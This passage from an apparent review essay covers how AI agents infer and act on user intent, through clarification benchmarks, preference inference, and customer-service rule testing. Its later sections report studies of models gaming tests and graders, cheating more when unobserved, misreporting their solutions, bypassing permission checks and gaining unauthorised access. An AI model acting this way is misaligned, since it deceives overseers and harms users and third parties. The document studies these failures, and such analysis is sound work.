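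Some of the lost information was about what the program does rather than what the user intends. A follow-up study, *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), removed particular kinds of detail from the same requests, and the success rate of the one agent it tested fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. The study estimated that information about the error, such as the message or the place where the program crashed, was about three times as strongly associated with success as a description of the expected behaviour. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the categories reliably, but they suggest that much of the drop comes from losing evidence about what the program does. An agent may understand that the user wants a crash fixed but be unable to fix it without the error message.

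In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whether to ask for clarification. They took tasks that models could already do, removed one or two details from each, and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. The tasks included changes to large programs, from SWE-Bench Pro, and tasks that require external tools, from MCP-Atlas. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

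| Tasks | Model | Full request | Incomplete, can't ask | Incomplete, may ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
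| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |

On MCP-Atlas, asking about the missing detail recovered 55% to 67% of the success that these three models had lost without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked often and did at least as well as with full requests, while Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely or never asked and gained nothing. The loss from a missing detail was also much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, perhaps because the code contains clues about what the developers want. But part of that difference comes from how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. Half of the MCP-Atlas tasks were ones that agents never completed without the missing detail, compared with 31% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

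### Guessing what the user probably wants

Pu and colleagues had agents attempt 233 incomplete versions of simulated office tasks to find out which details the agents could do without. The agents reliably supplied the missing detail in 15 cases, succeeded only some of the time in 54, and failed every time in 146. The other 18 had become different tasks that made sense without the missing detail. For example, if someone shortens "find all users between 18 and 34" to "find all users", an agent that lists every user has fulfilled the request.

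The team deliberately favoured details that seemed both important and hard to guess. Nobody, human or machine, can work out which of several customers a report should cover if nothing in the request or the files indicates it. We can't conclude much from the 146 failures about how well the models guess without knowing how many of these details an experienced office worker would have guessed.

Some of the successes are more informative. In one of the tasks that Vijayvargiya and colleagues used, the summary left out details of how a program should interpret years written with two digits in web dates. Qwen 3 Coder recalled the published standards and common conventions for such dates, judged that the program's cut-off year was arbitrary, and chose a correct solution with little exploration of the code. This is the kind of guess that a knowledgeable programmer would make. (The model may also have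 seen the actual repair in training, since the project is public.)

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that agents coped better with vague wording about an action than about its target. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. When the instruction named its target exactly, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and went no further than necessary, compared with 9% when it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several candidates. Making the action less explicit lowered the share of correct, limited runs only from 51% to 29%. A model can often use general knowledge to infer what people usually do with an old branch, but not to infer which of three old branches this user means.

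These experiments mostly test details that differ from one user to the next, for which the information is missing, so they don't show that models are bad at guessing. Models seem to do best on domain knowledge (the K in Zave and Jackson's formula), as with the two-digit years.

### Noticing that a guess is unsafe

When information is missing, a careful agent should notice and ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this by giving agents both full requests and summaries, and recording whether they asked a question in the first three turns. In the neutral instructions, they told the agents to ask if anything was unclear. In the stronger ones, they told the agents that their success depended on having all the relevant details. An ideal agent would ask about every summary and none of the full requests.

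| Model | Neutral: asked about summaries | Neutral: asked about full requests | Strong: asked about summaries | Strong: asked about full requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

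Only the two Sonnet models distinguished the summaries from the full requests at all well, although the summaries were far vaguer and should have been easy to tell apart. Sonnet 4 did best when strongly encouraged to ask clarifying questions. Sonnet 3.5 did best with moderate encouragement, when it asked about 91% of the summaries and 24% of the full requests. Llama asked about nearly everything when encouraged, which would annoy users, and Qwen never asked.

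An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed the gap and decided to guess, or it may plan to look for the answer in the code. The result for the user is similar either way. The same models did much better when the instructions made them ask, so without such instructions they failed at tasks they could have completed by asking.

Newer models still seldom ask for clarification when a task is incomplete. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks with each of four scaffolds. Each task's goal, context or constraints were made either vague or missing. For example, one task originally asked for the number of lines in a file. The vague version asked for a suitable summary of the file, and another version identified the file without saying what to produce. Agents asked a question in 9% to 11% of the incomplete tasks with three of the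 scaffolds, and in 27% with the fourth.

Agents that asked a question received no reply. To estimate how much an answer would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each such run with the average result that the same model and scaffold achieved on the full request.

| What was incomplete | Success rate | Estimated success rate if users had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
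| Goal vague | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints vague | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Even if their questions had been answered, the agents would have stayed far below 76.5%, mainly because they asked so rarely. Agents given no goal would have overtaken those given a vague one, because they would have recovered many more failed tasks by asking questions. Pu and colleagues similarly noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident but wrong assumption, whereas leaving the detail out sometimes made them realise that they needed to ask. A request that sounds complete may therefore be more dangerous than one that is obviously missing a detail.

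The zero for missing constraints needs a different explanation. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full requests, but no model succeeded with any scaffold, because every run that finished the task broke a rule that had been deleted from the request. In one scheduling task, the deleted rule banned the use of certain protected information. In the bug-finding trials, by contrast, newer models found many more flaws than older ones in the same code, so the code must have contained some evidence of the rules. The zero suggests either that these requests contained too little evidence of the missing rule or that all five models treat anything not forbidden as allowed. Testing experienced people on the same tasks would help to separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues didn't do this.

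A better sign that models are bad at judging risk is that their behavior barely changed with how much damage a mistake could do. Ji and colleagues varied whether an error would stay within a small test area or affect a shared system that other people relied on. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread. Uncertainty about the target had a larger effect, with agents acting in 71% of runs when the target was clear and 60% when it was vaguest. In the rule for when to ask, this means p had some effect on whether the agents acted and L had almost none.

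The burden of answering questions does affect how often models ask them, at least when the instructions mention it. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. In 300 attempts, the model asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. A model may need to be told about this burden before it adjusts how often it asks.

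Scaffolds are partly responsible for how seldom agents ask questions. Ji and colleagues found that one OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own scaffold and in 10.5% with another. They suspect that OpenAI's scaffold makes asking easier. They also ran every agent in a mode that executes commands without confirmation, which a model might reasonably interpret as a sign that the user doesn't want to be disturbed. The models they tested, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or inexpensive, and the behavior of larger models may depend more on how much damage a mistake could do.

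Even so, failing to stop and ask is the weakness with the most evidence. It appears in three separate benchmarks and in models from several companies. Models behaved similarly when they wrote tests from faulty code. Many could describe the right behaviour if told to look for mistakes first, but by default they accepted the code as it was.

### Asking a question that helps

Models are better at asking questions than at deciding whether to ask, but their questions vary widely. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4 usually explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there, such as which input caused the failure. DeepSeek-V2 asked straight away, often about technical details the user was unlikely to know. Llama asked general questions, such as whether there were any known workarounds, and got little information from the answers. Sonnet 4 got about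 as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

Getting the information wasn't always enough to solve a task. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the simulated user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the tasks and Haiku 26.8%. The difference probably comes from programming skill and how well each model used the answers.

Asking good questions also seems fairly easy to teach. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained a small model to ask about details that matter most for success and that a user could plausibly supply. It learned to prefer questions like "What URL appears in the error message?" to questions about a program's internal error handling. With its questions, a coding agent solved 36.8% of the underspecified tasks, the same as with GPT-5's questions and 88% of the agent's success rate with full requests. The small model asked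 an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

The users in all these experiments were language models given the full request. Real users forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes haven't decided what they want, so the gains from asking them would probably be smaller. But a real user may also know much more than the original request contained.

### Interviewing a client

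A bug report at least points to a problem, but a client who wants a new website may have thought very little about the details, and the agent has no code to explore yet. Jin and colleagues tested seven models in this situation. They cut 101 website descriptions to a sentence or two each and listed the 632 requirements that this removed. Each model then interviewed a simulated client, who revealed a requirement only if asked about it. The model could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, and could stop early.

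The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of the hidden requirements, while GPT-5.2 found 13% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 8%. Stopping early explains some of the low scores, since Opus 4.5 ended its interviews after about six turns, but GPT-5.2 used nearly all 20. Letting the models reason before each question made their questions more relevant but didn't reliably uncover more requirements. DeepSeek's share fell to 19%.

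Scores depended heavily on the kind of requirement. DeepSeek found 48% of the requirements about how users interact with the site and 46% of those about its content, but only 1% of those about visual style, such as layout. No model found more than 1% of the style requirements, although they made up roughly a third of the list. Asking what the client wants the site to look like would presumably have revealed some of them, so the models failed here mainly because they didn't raise the subject.

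The models may have been right not to ask about style. Many clients would be happy with any tasteful layout, and a designer can show them a draft and change it later. The benchmark counts a missed colour preference as heavily as a missed feature, but the rule for when to ask would give it much less weight because a wrong guess is so easy to correct. Even excluding style, though, DeepSeek missed about half of the requirements, and the other models missed more.

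Free-form conversation may be part of the problem. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes earlier results in which models that chatted freely with a client often started with generic questions and missed implicit requirements. It proposes guiding the model with a structured record of what experienced interviewers ask about. A checklist gives human interviewers a similar advantage, and one that included "visual style" would probably have raised every score in the study by Jin and colleagues.

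People can do the interviewing instead. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) gave a model transcripts of twelve interviews about cybersecurity operations, along with information about the organisation's tools. The model extracted the requirements people had stated, inferred others they hadn't, and linked each one to a passage in the transcript so that someone could check it.

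We don't know how human analysts would score on these tests. Jin and colleagues compared their simulated client with real people in 33 recorded interviews and found that it usually revealed requirements at the same points (a kappa of 0.73), but they didn't have trained analysts interview it under the same limits. If analysts found 80% of the hidden requirements, models would have a serious weakness at interviewing, whereas if they found 35%, the benchmark would mostly show how hard it is to discover details that a client has no reason to mention. The 2014–15 survey can't settle this because it records how often organisations regard hidden requirements as a serious problem, rather than how many they miss.

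### Asking about examples

Users often find it easier to judge an example than to describe a rule. TiCoder therefore has them judge tests on which its candidate programs disagree. After each answer, it discards the programs that don't fit. If there are 16 candidates and each answer rules out half of those remaining, four answers leave one.

Lahiri reports that in an experiment with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The developers also found the work less demanding, and the tests they approved remained useful for checking later versions of the program. The experiment was small and used benchmark problems, and Lahiri helped develop the tool. It also measured how well people judged the code, so it doesn't show that the model became better at inferring what they wanted.

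TiCoder is useful here mainly because it detects ambiguity in a request by running the candidate programs, so it can identify when to ask for clarification even if the model was confident about every candidate.

This works only if the candidates differ. Suppose a developer asks for a page that shows an invoice, and every candidate program returns any invoice to any logged-in customer. The programs agree on every input, so TiCoder has no basis for asking who may read the invoices, and the developer may not think to mention it. TiCoder could raise the question only if the model wrote at least one version that checks who owns the invoice, and for that the model would first have to infer that the developer might want the check.

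## Whether understanding intent makes an AI system follow it

A model that infers what a developer wants may still do something else. When models wrote tests for buggy Java methods, many could describe the correct behaviour but wrote tests that matched the faulty code when they could see it. That looks more like a bad habit than a conflict of aims. But in other experiments, some models could state what their users wanted but worked towards something different, and better inference would not be enough to correct that.

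### Trying to do what someone wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He later called this property "intent alignment", for example on the podcast AXRP (2021).

Christiano's definition of alignment covers a system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant buys you apples because it thinks you like them, but you prefer oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned, because it was trying to get you what you wanted. Learning more about you would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Likewise, an agent that wrongly assumes the accounts office wants private invoices can be fully aligned with its staff.

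*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets a stricter standard by requiring an agent to understand its user's intentions and achieve them reliably. By that standard, the mistake about the accounts office would count as an alignment failure. Either usage is defensible, but Christiano's is more useful here because it separates two failures with different remedies. If a model doesn't know a rule, telling it the rule helps, as it did for nine of the ten bugs that Claude Mythos 5 missed in Anthropic's blind code-review trials. If the model knows the rule but is trying to do something else, repeating the rule may help very little.

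Christiano admits that his definition is imprecise. It isn't clear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and he considers the phrase "what H wants", where H is the person, even more problematic. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things that phrase could refer to, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests.

Suppose the owner of the billing service instructs an agent to delete the login check from the invoice page. Her intention may be to let customers open an invoice straight from an email. If someone showed her the options, she might prefer links that each open a single invoice. She also has an interest in keeping strangers from reading her customers' bills, whether or not she has thought about it. An agent that followed the instruction exactly could fail to serve her intention, her preference and her interest.

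### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal goals

An agent could try to learn what people want by watching what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But people make mistakes, so the agent also has to work out which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent can't work this out from behaviour alone, even if it knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

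They describe a person with three objects:

- π, the policy, is what the person does in each situation.
- R, the reward function, gives a score to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it.
- p, the planner, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's skill, biases and errors.

The observer knows the person's behavior, π, and wants to find the reward function R, given that a planner p turns R into π, written p(R) = π. But every R fits some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. So everything the person does is compatible with every possible goal.

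The obvious reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints an explanation, and they point out that three absurd explanations are very short:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants exactly what he or she does, and never makes a mistake.
- The person hates everything he or she does, and always picks the worst available action.

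The three absurd explanations are short because any program that prints a sensible pair (p, R) needs only a few more instructions to apply p to R, which gives π, and a few more to turn π into any of the three. Each of them is therefore at most slightly longer than the sensible explanation. The sensible one is probably much longer than they are, because a full account of human planning has to include the details of human error. For example, in one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

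Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner p with goal R fits the behaviour, so does the reversed goal −R with a planner that reverses whatever goal it receives and then acts as p would. The second description is hardly longer than the first.

The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages as unreasonable, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable one. They also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are long.

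### The same problem in buggy code

Code fits this framework closely. The program's behaviour is π, the intended rule is R, and p is the process by which developers turn intentions into code, mistakes included. In one pair of p and R for the invoice lookup, the developers wanted customers to share invoices and wrote the handler correctly. In another, they wanted private invoices and forgot a check. In a third, as absurd as the reversed goal, they wanted to lock everybody out and got every line wrong.

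The second absurd explanation, that people want exactly what they do, amounts to the familiar practice of treating existing behaviour as the specification. A model follows this practice when it copies the expected values for its tests from faulty code.

To do better, an observer needs assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example, from Engler and colleagues, is "Programmers are usually right". Another is the assumption, in the earlier calculation about unchecked routes, that developers forget an owner check 2% of the time. Nobody could measure that rate from code alone, because counting mistakes requires knowing what the developers intended.

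Writing comments and repairs is also behaviour, so inferring intent from them raises the same problem. A comment is evidence only if its author was probably sincere and well informed. Benchmarks that score a model against the repaired version assume that the repair wasn't a new mistake. These assumptions are very safe, so people seldom notice making them.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge each other's goals and errors, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain what others were trying to do and where they went wrong, so the models have probably absorbed many of the same assumptions. The result therefore explains why a tool can't infer intent from code without such assumptions, but it gives no reason to think that models lack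 them.

### Preferences in an arranged environment

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) are more hopeful. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, they argue that people have already arranged the places where they live or work partly to suit themselves, so the condition of those places is evidence of what they want.

In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that she cares about it.

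The robot considers each reward function Alice might have and asks how likely the present state of the room would be if she had been acting on it. In symbols, it looks for the θ that maximises

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where s₀ is the state the robot finds, θ describes what Alice wants, and the sum covers every history τ that could have ended in s₀. Suppose an indifferent Alice would have broken a given vase half the time. One intact vase is then twice as likely if she is careful, and ten intact vases, each with its own independent risk, are about a thousand times as likely.

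Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds. In one, a toy train ran on batteries, and the robot's instructions mentioned only a door. One battery had been used up and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, and put in the remaining battery. Two methods that penalise a robot for changing things couldn't do this, because using up a battery is a change. In another world, the robot had no instructions at all. It found two apples in a basket near some trees and started to pick more.

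The method failed when the vase was far from any path Alice would have taken. Her indifference and her concern would both have left it intact, so the robot learned nothing from it and walked straight through. (This happened when the robot knew where Alice had started. If it had thought she could have started anywhere, it would have considered histories in which she passed the vase.)

These worlds were tiny, and the researchers gave the robot a correct model of how each world worked and a list of features that might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the model and the list with learned models. Their algorithm could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state from someone performing it.

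The method assumes that Alice usually picks actions that serve her goals. This is a normative assumption, so the work doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. It shows how much an observer can learn after making such an assumption.

A codebase is an environment that people have arranged, usually over many years. Somebody added an owner check to twenty invoice routes, and that effort is evidence of what they wanted, much like the unbroken vase. A customer selling her company is like the distant vase. If that has never happened, the code will look the same whatever the developers would have wanted. An agent that changes how the code handles such a case is relying on general knowledge about people, because it can't learn from the code what the developers would have wanted.

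### Models that act against intentions they can state

Early examples of AI systems gaming their tasks came from systems that couldn't understand what their designers intended. One program, which had no concept of a race, played a boat-racing game by going round in circles collecting points and never finished. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that this lack of understanding no longer explains such behaviour in language models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's model o3 programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. In some runs, o3 tried to raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring method instead of doing the work.

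After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. This doesn't quite prove that o3 was considering the user's intention while it was working, because models often recognise an overlooked problem when a question directs them to it. On some other tasks, o3 reliably thought that it had done what the user wanted, so at least some of its cheating may have come from misunderstanding.

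In METR's other test, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs of one task when METR added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. Because the prompt stated the intention, a failure to infer it can't be the main cause of the cheating. But o3 cheated unusually often on this task. Across its main set of software tasks, METR found cheating in only 0.7% of runs, though it thinks it missed some.

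*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description of what the user wanted, so any program that passed had to violate the description. The instructions told the model that the description took priority over the tests and that it should stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

In one version, the researchers changed a single expected value. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when they came from large software projects, and 2.9% when they were short self-contained problems. The changed value could have looked like new information about what the user wanted, much as code and a help page can disagree about who may read invoices. That explanation doesn't work for a second version, in which the tests required two different answers for the same input. GPT-5 could pass these tests only by cheating,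 and it did so in 54% of the large-project tasks.

The rates depended heavily on the setup. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones. Strict instructions helped much less on the large-project tasks. When models could end those tasks by flagging them for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Much of the cheating therefore happened when models knew the stated intention and had no easy way to stop. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less with the same option.

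Newer models seem to cheat less than these, but they still cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when its instructions warned against it. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Zhong and colleagues used different problems, so we can't compare these figures with GPT-5's.

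peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports early results from a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 took them in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did so more often, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

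The drop suggests that Fable 5.2 could tell the shortcut was unwelcome, but that this affected its choice mainly when it had reason to think someone was checking. The added line might also have made it read the task's rules more strictly. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported what its solution did, which made the cheating hard to see.

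In its constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let that influence a choice. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, so low rates of misbehaviour in such audits are weaker evidence than they look.

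### Following the grader instead of the user

Cheating of this kind may come from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. If the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

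Researchers face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem here with a model instead of a person. They can see what the model does but can't tell which goal produced it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, get around this by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of it on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If the model aims to satisfy the grader, the two copies should behave differently in a predictable direction.

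Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of o3 saved during its training, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
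|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model trying to please OpenAI's leadership would have broken the promise less often in the first column, where the leadership wanted honesty. The late version broke it much more often there. It had learned what both the leadership and the grader wanted, and it acted on what it believed the grader wanted, often making that choice explicit in its written reasoning.

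The model was honest 91% of the time when it believed honesty earned reward. An evaluator who saw only those runs might have concluded it was well aligned. A better understanding of human intentions wouldn't fix the problem and might hide it, because a model that knows what people want can predict more accurately what a well-designed grader will reward.

These versions of o3 were never products, and safety training might have changed the result. On average across 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader rose during training, but the strength of the trend varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for a version that others had trained to cheat on tests.

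The same distinction could matter for ordinary programming. An agent that writes code until the tests pass is repeatedly checking its work against something like a grader, while what the user wants may be in a sentence it read an hour earlier. When the tests are wrong, the agent has to decide whether to follow them or the user's request.

### Rules that nobody gave the agent

Companies now use agents to serve customers directly, which puts the agent in the position of the invoice handler. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. Its instructions told it to identify the user, and the tool for changing reservations accepted any reservation number. Neither stated that the user had to own the reservation.

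AgenTest first looks for such rules. One language model reads the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools, and uses general knowledge to suggest rules that nobody wrote down. AgenTest then turns each rule into a scenario with a starting condition, a request and a required outcome, and has a simulated customer act it out. The researchers tested an existing benchmark's agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They ran each agent on two inexpensive models, and two of the researchers reviewed every run.

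The agents broke 89 of the rules with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 with Qwen-3.8-Flash. The table divides these rules by the cause of the failure.

| Cause | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had stated the rule | 45 | 44 |
| The agent ignored a stated rule | 27 | 32 |
| The agent tried to follow a stated rule and got it wrong | 17 | 45 |

Unstated rules caused a large share of the failures, including nearly all of the most alarming ones, in which agents acted on another customer's property. This happened in 9 scenarios with one model and 10 with the other, and the relevant rule was unstated in all but one scenario for each model. But many failures would have remained even if every rule had been stated. With Qwen-3.8-Flash, almost two-thirds of the broken rules were already in the agent's instructions or tool descriptions.

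An agent that ignores a company's rule may be trying to do something other than what the company wanted, or it may have lost track of the rule in a long conversation. To tell which, researchers could stop the agent just before it acts and ask what the rule is. If it can answer, it knew the rule and was about to break it, although the question itself might change what it does next.

The counts also depend partly on guesses about what the companies would want, because the companies are fictional and nobody could ask them. The reviewers judged that about 19% of the rules suggested from general knowledge were wrong, for example because a rule forbade something the company had no reason to forbid. They confirmed each violation by hand, but they still relied on their own idea of how an airline should work.

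Most of the failures occurred when the simulated customers did things like state a false premise, or reveal that a request was over the limit only when the agent asked. Real customers do these things too, sometimes on purpose. When the simulated customers behaved straightforwardly, the agents broke only 6 rules in 504 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

GPT-4.1, which suggested the rules, is older than the models that broke them. So a model asked to list a company's likely rules can produce many that a newer model doesn't apply while serving a customer. Quan and colleagues didn't ask the newer models to list the rules, which would have shown whether they knew them.

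The company can enforce a rule such as ownership without relying on the agent, by making the reservation tool refuse any request from someone who doesn't own the reservation. A developer would fix the invoice lookup the same way. Rules about conversation, such as the rule that a customer must clearly agree before the agent makes a change, are harder to build into a tool.

### Acting within a mandate

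An agent will always meet situations that its instructions don't cover, so a company also has to decide what the agent should do then. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose giving each agent a "delegation envelope", a range of actions that somebody has approved in advance. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and outside it either hands over to a person or does nothing.

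In one example, an employee's meeting moves and an agent has to rebook the trip. The agent is allowed to book a new domestic flight in the same cabin if the extra cost is at most $200, but it asks first if the extra cost is close to that limit. It can't change an international trip without approval, however good the new itinerary is.

When the agent isn't sure whether an action is inside the envelope, Armesto and Kolb would let it act only if the probability that it is inside exceeds a threshold, which is higher for more serious actions. The earlier rule for clarifying questions also sets a threshold that rises with the stakes. It lets an agent act without asking only when p, the chance that its guess is right, is at least 1 − c/L. If a question takes one minute (c) and a mistake wastes ten (L), the threshold is 90%. If a mistake wastes 6,000 minutes, the threshold is about 99.98%.

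Limits on single actions aren't always enough. A company may let an employee draft payments and approve them, but forbid anyone from doing both for the same payment. An agent that checked each step separately would miss the violation. Armesto and Kolb have not tested their proposal in experiments, and it can't supply rules that nobody has thought of. Its advantage is that an unforeseen action falls outside the envelope by default, so an agent unsure whether it may charge Bob's card would ask first. The drawback is that agents would sometimes interrupt people about actions they would have gladly allowed.

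Christiano expects an aligned system to decide for itself whether to ask the user, by considering how important the decision is, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be. He adds that it may get this wrong and fail to ask when it should have. So when an agent doesn't ask before taking a damaging action, that alone doesn't show whether it misjudged what the user would mind or gave the user's wishes little weight.

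### How often agents exceed their authority

Measurements from real use suggest that current agents seldom seriously exceed their authority. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored inside the company, and the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal.

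That figure is reassuring about the average request, but most requests give a model no reason to exceed its authority. The rate among tasks where a permission check blocked the model would be more informative, and it must be higher. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. In the billing service, an agent with that weakness might open an invoice for anyone who claimed to own it.

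The reported cases do not clearly fit a simple reading of Christiano's definition. A model that bypasses a permission check to finish a user's task is, in one sense, trying to do what the user wants. But users and their employers usually also want the check to work, and a model that overstates its authorisation has at least noticed that it needed authorisation. Such a model seems to have given the explicit request too much weight compared with wishes that nobody repeated in the prompt.

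Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet.

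Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's own tests, though it covers only access to outside systems, not smaller oversteps.

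In Zave and Jackson's terms for requirements, the testers had given Claude a false K, a statement about the environment that the task depended on. They had asked Claude to attack a simulated system, and nobody wanted it to do the same to a real one. A model in that position could break into a stranger's computer while trying to do exactly what its users intended, just as the handbrake controller released the brake in a parked car. Whether Claude should have realised that the systems were real depends on what evidence it had seen by then and how it responded.
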